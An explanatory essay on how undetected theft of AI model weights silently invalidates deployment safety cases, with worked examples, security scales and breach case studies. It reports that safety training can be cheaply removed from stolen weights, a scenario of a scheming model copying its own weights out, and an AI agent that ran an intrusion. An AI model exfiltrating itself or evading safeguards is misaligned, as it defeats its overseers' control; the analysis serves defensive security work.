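# Undetected theft of AI model weights and what it does to safety cases

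## What does a safety case for one deployment claim, and where does weight security enter?

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with the file, modest supporting software and enough chips can run the model. RAND, an American policy research institute, warned in a 2024 study of weight security that someone who steals the weights gains the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

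Several leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret and have begun to justify deploying these models with safety cases. A safety case argues, claim by claim and with evidence for each, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Much of the argument usually concerns safeguards the developer runs around the model, such as filters and account checks, which a stolen copy runs without. If the developer never learns of the theft, nobody who relies on the safety case has a reason to revise it.

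### The weights and what surrounds them

Users of a closed model have no direct access to its weights. They send requests through an app or an API (the interface that connects outside software to the developer's servers), and the servers run the model and return its answers. Every exchange passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can add checks along the way.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists a plausible set of six checks for a hypothetical developer, only one of which is built entirely into the model's weights.

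| Safeguard | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to turn down harmful requests | In the weights |
| Identity checks | Make it hard for a banned user to open a new account | Outside |
| Input and output filters | Separate models read each request and answer, block harmful ones and log them | Outside |
| Account bans | Suspend and then ban users who keep making suspicious requests; staff report the worst cases to the authorities | Outside |
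| Jailbreak bounty | Pays people who report a jailbreak, meaning a trick for getting past the safeguards | Outside |
| Patching | Retrains the model and the filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks | Both, but a copy gets no updates after it leaves |

The developer can also restrict access to the model, or shut it off altogether.

The same weights can be deployed with different filters, as two Anthropic products show. Anthropic's system card (the technical document accompanying a release) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. The weights are identical, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of the company's latest risk assessment. Fable 5 has broader blocking filters and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only.

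Filters can also be turned off by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The model itself worked normally throughout. According to ai.rud.is, the flag that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have caught.

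A stolen copy of the weights keeps the model's trained refusals, but a thief who can edit the weights can remove those refusals with further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on current methods for making safeguards survive such edits.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model. Distillation instead trains a new model on the original's outputs, which the distiller collects by sending a large number of requests through the ordinary interface. The new model picks up some of the original's skill.

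Distillers need accounts and have to send traffic through the developer's servers, so the developer has a chance to catch them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also makes its models' outputs less useful as training data, for instance by having a smaller model paraphrase the working text that appears between an agent's actions. This doesn't protect the weight file, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects theft to become comparatively more attractive as the company closes off distillation and other ways of extracting the model's abilities.

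### The four parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from industries like nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, carry the idea over to advanced AI and divide a case into four parts:

- **Scope:** the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, while an AI assistant watches for violations and flags them to staff.
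- **Objectives:** what "safe enough" means. Their example is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event killing 1,000 people or more.
- **Arguments:** a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence:** test results, expert judgements and other material supporting the claims.

The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks the case before it goes to whoever decides on release.

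Scope is the part of a safety case most relevant to theft. Buhl and colleagues include "who can access the model and in what ways" among the scope's key elements, and theft changes that access. A developer can define the scope carefully and collect honest evidence within it, yet reach a conclusion that doesn't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere.

### Two kinds of claim

Take a hypothetical model and call it Heron. Its developer has tested it and found that, with no safeguards, it could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer wants to sell access anyway, and argues as follows:

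1. People can use Heron only through the developer's interface.
2. Every request and every answer on that interface passes through filters for biological misuse.
3. Hired testers (a "red team") tried to get past the filters, and needed more time than a novice would be willing to spend.
4. If someone finds a better jailbreak, the developer will notice and fix the filters, or restrict access, before much harm results.
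5. So Heron, served this way, does not raise the risk of a biological attack above the agreed threshold.

Claims 2 to 5 are deployment-specific, meaning they hold only while Heron runs where the developer's safeguards apply. A weights-level claim is about the model itself and holds no matter who runs the model or where. "Heron knows too little virology to help anyone" would be a weights-level claim, but the developer's tests have ruled it out.

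Weight security enters the safety case through Claim 1, which depends on the secure-weights premise that no unauthorised party holds a usable copy of the weights. The filter tests provide no evidence for this premise. Even if the red team spent a year failing to get a single harmful answer out of Heron, the developer would learn nothing about whether someone had copied the weights.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction between an inability case, based on what a model cannot do, and a control case, based on the measures that keep people from misusing what it can do. These don't match the two kinds of claim exactly, because an inability argument can also depend on the setting. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with superhuman powers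 of persuasion that the developer uses only to sort items into categories, with no room to write out its reasoning. The model can't persuade anyone in that setting, but this reassurance no longer holds once a thief has the weights. So a reviewer can't rely on an argument's label and has to ask whether each claim would still hold if someone else ran the model.

The dependence is easy to see in the mathematics that Clymer and colleagues use to turn red-team results into a risk estimate. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts by novices to cause a large-scale harm, and $D$ the expected damage from each success. Let $f_T(t)$ be the distribution of the time novices are willing to invest, and $p(t)$ the probability of success after time $t$. The expected harm is then

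$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Safeguards enter this formula by slowing people down. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes $Q$ requests per unit of time, and let $E(r)$ be the total time lost to evading safeguards by the point where the model has answered $r$ requests. Then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here "pre" means the model without safeguards and "post" means the model with them. A novice who faces the safeguards makes the same progress as one who doesn't, but $E(r)$ later. If the delay is long enough, most novices give up before they succeed, and the risk falls.

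The red team measures $E(r)$ on a system that imitates the developer's deployment. A thief with a stolen copy has no filters to evade and no accounts to lose, and once the thief has trained away the refusals, $E(r)$ is zero. The "post" curve is then the same as the "pre" curve, and the safeguards contribute nothing to the estimate.

### What published cases do with the premise

Balesni and colleagues are the most explicit about the role of weight security. They write about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. One of their core arguments is that control measures would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one. This depends on the assumption that the measures are always running, and they call theft or publication of the weights, or of the key insights needed to reproduce the system, "a major reason for this assumption to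 fail". The supporting arguments, that the system is not inclined to scheme, also depend on the weights not being stolen or published, since someone who holds them could retrain the system.

Balesni and colleagues also want security to match the attackers a system might attract, including nation-states. They count the AI itself as a potential attacker, since in one of their threat scenarios a model copies its own weights to servers it controls. They state adequate security as a premise and refer the reader to RAND, without arguing that any developer's security is good enough. That is reasonable in a paper about evaluations, but a real safety case would need to make the argument.

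The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, is closer to Heron. Its central claim is that if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, risk stays below the threshold. A separate claim is that the safeguards *will* stay in place. The evidence for this is the developer's own procedural commitments and a single sentence stating that no outside actor seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

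None of the claims in the case mentions theft of the weights. The paper covers only safeguards applied to an API and explicitly sets aside some other topics, such as harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond, but theft is not among them. A generous reader could count theft as "removing safeguards", but the premise that the weights are secure would then rest entirely on the sentence containing that phrase.

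The case is partly protected against theft because it covers only novices with less than $30,000, who are not going to break into a frontier AI company, though someone more capable could steal the weights and pass them a copy. Theft also weakens the backup plan. In a simulation with example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a jailbreak defeats all the safeguards, which leaves time for the developer's one-month response. The last resort within that month is to restrict access to the model, which the developer cannot do for a copy on someone else's machines.

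Judging a real company's version of the premise requires some scale for attackers. RAND's study provides the usual one, with five security levels. Each describes a system that can probably stop the stated kind of attack, as well as the weaker ones above it in the list:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
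- **SL4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence agencies of major states.
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, makes both kinds of claim. The company argues that its weaker models would give attackers little help "even if fully accessible to them". This is a weights-level claim, so it would still hold if the weights were stolen. For its stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the argument on known biological weapons depends on filters, user vetting and weight security, so Anthropic has to assume that the weights have not been stolen.

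Two of the report's threat variants involve weight theft. In one, the attacker steals the weights for private use, and Anthropic argues that most attackers would find the theft very challenging. In the other, a thief builds a version without safeguards and makes it widely available. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to do it "without our becoming aware and taking action to shut it down". This argument depends on detection, so it applies to a copy that circulates openly. For a copy kept private, the only defence the report offers is the difficulty of stealing the weights. The report also lists seven things that Anthropic monitors to check that its reasoning on biological weapons still holds, including new jailbreaks, leaked credentials and filters that behave differently across cloud platforms. The list does not include signs of weight theft, although the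 report discusses weight security in a separate appendix.

Anthropic also limits the premise to certain attackers. The February report claims that theft would be difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state ...". This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, without the protection against more capable insiders. The exclusion makes some sense for a threat model about individuals and small groups, as long as a state that stole the weights didn't share them. It makes less sense for new kinds of biological weapon, where the worry is well-resourced programmes. Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 security for any model that could significantly help such programmes. In February it avoided the problem by arguing that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough.

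According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still excludes sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, from the attackers Anthropic's protections are meant to stop. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the secure-weights premise holds against them, and it says no frontier developer can currently stop them. The report lists ten security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights. The public version redacts caveats on six of these controls without identifying which six, so an outsider can't really judge how much the controls support the premise.

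## What does a theft do to the safety case, and why can it not be undone?

Suppose someone copies Heron's weights one night in March, and nobody at the company notices. The developer's five claims then fare as follows:

1. *People can use Heron only through the developer's interface.* This is now false, because the thief can run Heron on other machines.
2. *Every request and answer on that interface passes through filters.* Still true, but the thief doesn't use the interface.
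3. *The red team needed more time to beat the filters than a novice would spend.* Also still true. The thief has no filters to beat.
4. *The developer will notice a better jailbreak and respond before much harm results.* True for customers. The developer sees nothing of what the thief does, and has no access to restrict.
5. *Heron, served this way, does not raise the risk of a biological attack above the threshold.* This depends on how much weight the words "served this way" carry.

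Read narrowly, Claim 5 covers only the risk from customers, so it can still be true after the theft. But the people who approve a release want assurance of a broader claim, that Heron will not enable a catastrophe. The theft takes away the developer's reason for believing that broader claim. It doesn't necessarily make the claim false, since a thief who never runs the copy does no harm, but the claim may well be false if the copy reaches someone who wants to build a weapon.

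Even the narrow claim is a bit weaker than it looks, because someone who has the weights can search for jailbreaks in private, without risking an account ban, and then try them on the public service. The filters are separate models, so this helps less if the thief didn't copy them. If the thief did, the red team's estimate in Claim 3 is probably too optimistic.

### "The case was never about stolen copies"

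A developer could object that it never promised anything about stolen copies. For Balesni and colleagues, a safety case covers one particular setting, and a thief's data centre is a different one. A better version of the objection is that refusing to release Heron wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the weights sit in storage whether or not the developer sells access. On this view, the risk of theft comes from the decision to train the model and keep it.

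This is partly right, but the developer used Claim 1, that only customers have access to Heron, as a premise, so it can't then say that the case doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The developer could drop Claim 1 and argue only about customers, but then its conclusion would cover only customers. An objective like the one Buhl and colleagues suggest, a ceiling on the yearly probability of mass deaths, also covers deaths caused with a stolen copy.

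European rules also cover theft. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives AI companies a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to security good enough that the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft are acceptable". They must maintain that security throughout the model's life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A signatory can still address theft in a separate document from the argument about filters, and the objection is then valid as long as whoever decides on release reads both.

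### Silent invalidation

An undetected theft causes silent invalidation, in which a premise of the safety case becomes false while the evidence the developer sees stays the same. The day after the theft, the filters block what they blocked before, customers send the usual requests, and the red team's report is as accurate as it was before.

After a theft, the important change is that a copy of the weights is on somebody else's computer, whereas other failures tend to leave something for the developer to find. An outsider who discovers a jailbreak may report it through the bounty programme. The lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters also went unnoticed at first, but the fault was in Anthropic's own systems, where staff could eventually find and fix it.

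A developer may have done good work even if its weights were stolen. A safety case is *false* if its conclusion doesn't hold, and *unjustified* if the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose Heron's developer kept the weights on isolated machines, let only a few staff near them and paid outside experts to attack the setup, but a thief got in through a software flaw that nobody knew about. The safety case was justified when the developer wrote it, and the evidence is the same as before, but a premise is now false. If another developer only asserted in a single sentence that its weights were secure, and by luck they were, its safety case would be unjustified even though the conclusion was true.

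By asking for evidence, a reviewer can catch a developer whose weights are secure only by luck, but even a careful reviewer cannot tell from a well-evidenced safety case that the weights have been stolen undetected. Good evidence only makes this less likely. If fifty developers are each 98% confident that their weights are secure, and their confidence is well founded, then on average one of them is wrong.

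Whether a theft happened and whether an alarm went off are separate matters, which gives four combinations:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft** | The developer believes, correctly, that someone has the weights. The premise is still false, but the developer can withdraw the safety case and warn people. | The developer believes the weights are secure, and is wrong. This is silent invalidation. |
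| **No theft** | The developer suspects a theft that didn't happen. The premise is true, but the developer may stop relying on it. | The developer believes the weights are secure, and is right. |

An alarm only counts here if somebody recognises it. If a warning sits unread in a log, the developer is still in the "no alarm" column, where it believes and does the same things whether or not a thief has the weights. False alarms may also leave some doubt after the investigation, because it is hard to prove that nobody stole a copy, and staff who have investigated several may be slow to believe a real one.

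### Why the developer cannot take the copy back

Copying a file leaves the original in place, which helps to hide the theft and means there is nothing to restore afterwards.

A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, because a password only works while the company's server accepts it. Stolen weights don't depend on the developer's servers, so even if the developer retrains, replaces or deletes Heron, the thief's copy will keep answering questions exactly as it did when it was stolen.

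A developer can update, restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers, and see who is using it for what (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Heron's developer can do none of this with the stolen copy. It also can't cap the number of requests, so a thief with enough chips can run the model continuously.

The best evidence on what happens to weights outside a developer's control comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, but went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a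 month. A developer can stop offering such a model, but Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies that already exist.

Unlike a published copy, a stolen one may have a single holder, who has good reasons to keep quiet about it, and the police could in principle seize the machines that store it. But they would have to know that there was a theft, who did it and where the copy is. If nobody detected the theft, they know none of this. Even if they find one copy, they can't easily show that it was the only one.

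A secret theft is worse than publication in one respect, because defenders don't prepare for a model they believe is secure. When a company publishes its weights, everyone knows, and defenders can download the model, test it and prepare.

### Trained refusals come off cheaply

The copy does keep its refusal training. Recent experiments suggest that this wouldn't hold up a determined thief for long.

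Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, searching for the settings that did the most damage to the safeguards. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. They only counted an attack if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has stopped refusing but lost much of its ability isn't much of a threat. The safeguards failed on all 21 models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, and every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack.

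These models had at most eight billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, but there is some evidence from larger models. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of a safety evaluation, covers Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that the evaluators rated roughly level with GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A tester cut its refusals from 100% to 5% with about ten hours of work and less than $500 of computing, and the model kept its core abilities. This account is second-hand, but it fits with older results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200.

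Removing a model's guardrails once required time and deep expertise but has become much more accessible, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Anyone who can steal weights from a leading AI company can presumably do it. For Heron, removing what remains of the delay $E(r)$ might cost about as much as a cheap laptop.

The safeguards around a closed model can be much stronger than those on an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A thief who stole Claude's weights would not get the filters, so this result is little evidence of how a stolen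 copy would behave.

### How long the copy stays dangerous

A stolen copy of Heron doesn't weaken over time, but the models that anyone can download for free improve. Once one of them is as good as Heron at the dangerous task, an attacker has little need for the stolen copy.

To put this a bit more precisely, let $h_{\text{copy}}$ be the harm per month that attackers could be expected to do with the copy, and $h_{\text{open}}(t)$ the harm that the same attackers could do with the best downloadable model $t$ months after the theft. If downloadable models catch up after $L$ months, the theft adds

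$$\Delta = \int_0^L \big(h_{\text{copy}} - h_{\text{open}}(t)\big)\,dt$$

After $L$ months the copy is as capable as ever, but the theft no longer adds to the harm. That isn't very comforting if it's because everyone now has a model as dangerous as Heron.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index of ability, which gives an estimate of $L$. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap on the day Kimi's weights came out, 64 days, is more relevant to a theft, because a thief who copied Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of the best downloadable model for about two months, at least on this index.

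Other measurements give longer gaps. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the general lag at four months. The gap also seems wider on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates are too low.

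The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

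These numbers don't directly apply to Heron, whose danger lies in biology. AISI warns against using its cyber results to infer other abilities, and a model could easily be two months ahead in general and a year ahead in virology. All the estimates also measure the lead from when a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so someone who steals a model before its release gets a longer lead.

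The EU has written a version of this reasoning into its rules. Under the Code of Practice, a developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The experts who chaired the drafting give a rationale consistent with this exemption in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They interpret "systemic risk" in the AI Act as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Stealing an older model adds nothing at that level if anyone can already download a better one.

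The exemption makes sense if a model is weaker than a downloadable one at everything, but the sentence creating it doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores above Claude Fable 5, a model from June. If an overall score were the test, Anthropic could already stop protecting Fable 5's weights under this commitment. But Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, has the same weights. Comparing models capability by capability would be much safer. A developer who relies on the exemption should have to show that the downloadable model is at least as good at whatever made its own model dangerous.

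### How much does a theft add?

Some people think a theft does little to the safety case. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that free models had closed the gap, so it was pointless to argue about who should have access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* applies similar reasoning to theft, arguing that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights are worth little extra to a thief. Banerjee also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access, since a state like Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI's prices.

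But Banerjee thinks that stealing an unreleased model could be very valuable if the model speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI internally uses a future model that makes its researchers five times as productive. A country that stole this model could speed up its own research by the same factor, and might overtake the leaders. The theft would still be valuable even if open-weight models caught up with the stolen model months later, because the thief would use those months to build something better.

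The history of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the advantage from stealing a model can shrink within months and still matter. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 as the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. The advantage from a theft in April would therefore have shrunk a great deal by September. But those five months were the entire head start that Anthropic was trying to give the defenders, who used Mythos Preview in that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone who stole the model in April could have searched for the same vulnerabilities before the defenders fixed them.

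The sceptics are probably right about a theft of last season's public model, but not about a theft of an unreleased one with a dangerous new ability. Heron's developer also can't fully agree with them. It runs filters because it believes that Heron would be dangerous in the wrong hands without them, so it can't also say that a stolen, unfiltered Heron is harmless. It can argue that the filters keep out millions of potential users, while a theft gives the model to one group that may have no interest in biological terrorism. That argument is reasonable, but the developer would have to defend it, including the assumption that the group never passes the copy on.

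### One intrusion, several false cases

The thief might also keep access to the company's systems after stealing Heron. Suppose the company finishes training Heron 2 in September and stores it on the same systems. It writes a new safety case with new tests, but reuses Claim 1. The evidence for Claim 1 is the same list of security controls, plus another six months without a known incident. If the March intruder still has access, Heron 2's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, and the new case relies on a false premise from the start.

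Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many chances like this, because security is hard. Banerjee also thinks anyone who steals the weights has probably taken many of the company's algorithmic secrets too. Those secrets could undermine later safety cases even if the company throws the intruder out before Heron 2 exists, because a thief with enough chips could use them to train a similar model.

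A reviewer who looks at one safety case at a time will miss the risk of several models being stolen together. Suppose the reviewer accepts a 2% chance per year of an undetected theft for each of three models. If the thefts were independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be $0.02^3$, or eight in a million. But if all three models sit on the same storage behind the same controls, an intruder who can reach one can probably reach the others, and the chance of losing all three is close to 2%.

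## Have model weights been stolen, and what does the absence of an alarm show?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with RAND's 2024 study, which counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly.

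Both can be right, because weights can leak without a break-in. The best-known leak involved LLaMA, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. The other likely case is a model from the French company Mistral, which turned up on a public website in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had given out the weights themselves, and someone with permission to have them seems to have passed them on.

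These leaks were obvious because the leakers posted the weights publicly. Heron's developer has more to fear from a covert theft, in which someone copies the weights and keeps quiet about it. Such a theft becomes public only if someone detects, confirms and discloses it.

### The closest thing to a confirmed theft

No leading developer appears to have announced a theft of its weights since December 2025. The closest case is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers.

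On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first public notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). A month later, the company revised this after its investigation of the same breach found that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). By then Fireworks had suffered another intrusion, on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

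This may or may not count as weight theft, because "incomplete models" could mean models partway through training or fragments of files, and the intruders may not have got a usable copy. The models also belonged to Fireworks' customers, not to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*), and 林 links the attack to a trade in stolen access to AI models, so the intruders may have had no interest in the weights.

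For about a month, customers had a notice in which Fireworks reported no detected access to their models, although intruders had accessed at least some of them. By then, Fireworks had already found the intruders and was looking for damage. A developer that hasn't found an intruder has even less reason to assume that no detected access means no access.

*Security incident disclosure* (2026), by Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, describes a July intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The company found that the agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. It did not announce a theft of weights, but the Fireworks intruders also started with credentials.

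### Nineteen months at Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company didn't involve weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents about the chips and data centres that Google uses to train and run its models. Prosecutors reconstructed the dates in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account |
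| 2 May 2023 | The uploads to that account stop, after more than 1,000 files |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding, now in China, uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google notices |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding tells an investigator that the files were a record of his own work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google learns that Ding presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |

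Google therefore discovered the copying about nineteen months after it began, and almost eight months after the last upload to the first account.

Google used software to monitor certain transfers out of its network. It also logged what employees uploaded and flagged people who logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Ding got around the transfer monitoring by pasting text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance on three days in December while Ding was in China.

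Google did get an alarm on 2 December, but it concerned the new batch of files. Google seems to have accepted Ding's signed statement for the time being, and Ding didn't mention the thousand files he had uploaded earlier. Later that month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to trial evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A record of the original uploads was in Google's logs the whole time, but nobody recognised it as evidence of theft until there was a reason to look.

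It took even longer to work out what Ding had taken. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 a year later. When the judge was weighing the verdict, the government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

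The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes the nineteen months more worrying, because a competent spy with the same access would presumably not have uploaded a second batch from China or pitched to investors in public.

Heron's developer can't use this case to estimate its own chance of catching a weight thief. A frontier model's weights take up far more space than a thousand PDFs, and Google's monitoring might well have detected a transfer that large. This is also only one case, and the public knows about it only because Google eventually noticed.

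### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the victim's discovery of it. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins, publishes the median across its cases every year. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put the median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 2015 it was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel, a site that reported more of Mandiant's figures.

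Six months without an alarm doesn't show that a developer has had no intruders, even if intruders are detected after 14 days on average.

The median combines different kinds of attackers. Criminals who lock a company's files for ransom have to announce themselves, which ends the dwell time. Mandiant contrasts them with espionage groups and malicious insiders, who try to stay as long as possible and hide in places like edge devices (routers, firewalls and similar equipment at a network's border), which many companies don't monitor. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and cases of North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities, according to Endigest, which publishes machine-written summaries of engineering posts. These cases most resemble a theft of Heron's weights.

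Many victims don't find the intruder themselves either. Fixed Intel reports that 52% of victims detected the breach internally and 34% learned of it from an outside party. The remaining 14% probably heard from the attackers, for instance through a ransom note. Outsiders can often help with an ordinary breach because stolen passwords and customer records tend to turn up where others can find them. They would have much less to see if a thief ran Heron on private machines.

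The bigger problem is that Mandiant can only measure the dwell time of intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies suffer an intrusion. Sixty eventually discover it, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and forty never do. After 14 days, only thirty of the 100 companies know about their intruder. Half of all the victims know only once fifty of the sixty have found out, which could easily take several months. If fewer than fifty companies ever found out, that point would never come. The published median would be 14 days in all of these cases.

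The SolarWinds espionage campaign shows how long an intrusion can go undetected. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, by September 2019. In spring 2020 they slipped a backdoor into an update that about 18,000 customers installed, including several US government agencies. The security firm FireEye, rather than SolarWinds or the government, discovered the campaign in December 2020, about fifteen months after the break-in, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. If the hackers had not attacked FireEye, the campaign might have continued for much longer.

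### Which thefts become public

The record includes only cases that somebody noticed, and this selection effect favours thefts that are easy to notice. Leakers who publish the weights enter the record straight away, as do criminals who send a ransom note and insiders who make a mistake, such as Ding. A spy who copies the weights once, leaves and never shows them to anyone enters it only if detection is good or the spy is unlucky.

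The number of publicly known thefts is roughly the number of actual thefts multiplied by the chance that the victim notices and by the chance that the victim tells the public. An empty record could mean that any of the three is low, so it is compatible with quite a lot of theft. In an invented example, if ten developers had each had a model stolen, and each had a 10% chance of detecting the theft, the chance that none of them noticed would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

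The absence of an alarm is as compatible with no theft as with undetected theft. Undetected thefts would be missing from the public record, but that isn't evidence that any have happened, and there are ordinary reasons why they might not have. Model weights are large files that are difficult to move out unseen, and someone who mainly wants a capable model can download one for free or distil one. The public record doesn't let us distinguish these explanations from undetected theft, so we can't use it to estimate a theft rate.

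Known cases also give a distorted picture of the thieves. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that the people to worry about are careless researchers and clumsy employees. Defences based on that conclusion would catch more of the people developers already tend to catch.

### What a quiet year is worth

Heron's developer has more evidence than the public because it knows whether its own alarms have gone off. If a year passes without an alarm, how much more confident should the developer be that Heron's weights haven't been stolen?

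Let $p$ be the chance that someone steals the weights during the year, estimated before checking for an alarm. Let $d$ be the detection probability, which is the chance that a theft during that year, by whichever attackers the developer has in mind, raises an alarm that staff recognise. Assume for now that there are no false alarms.

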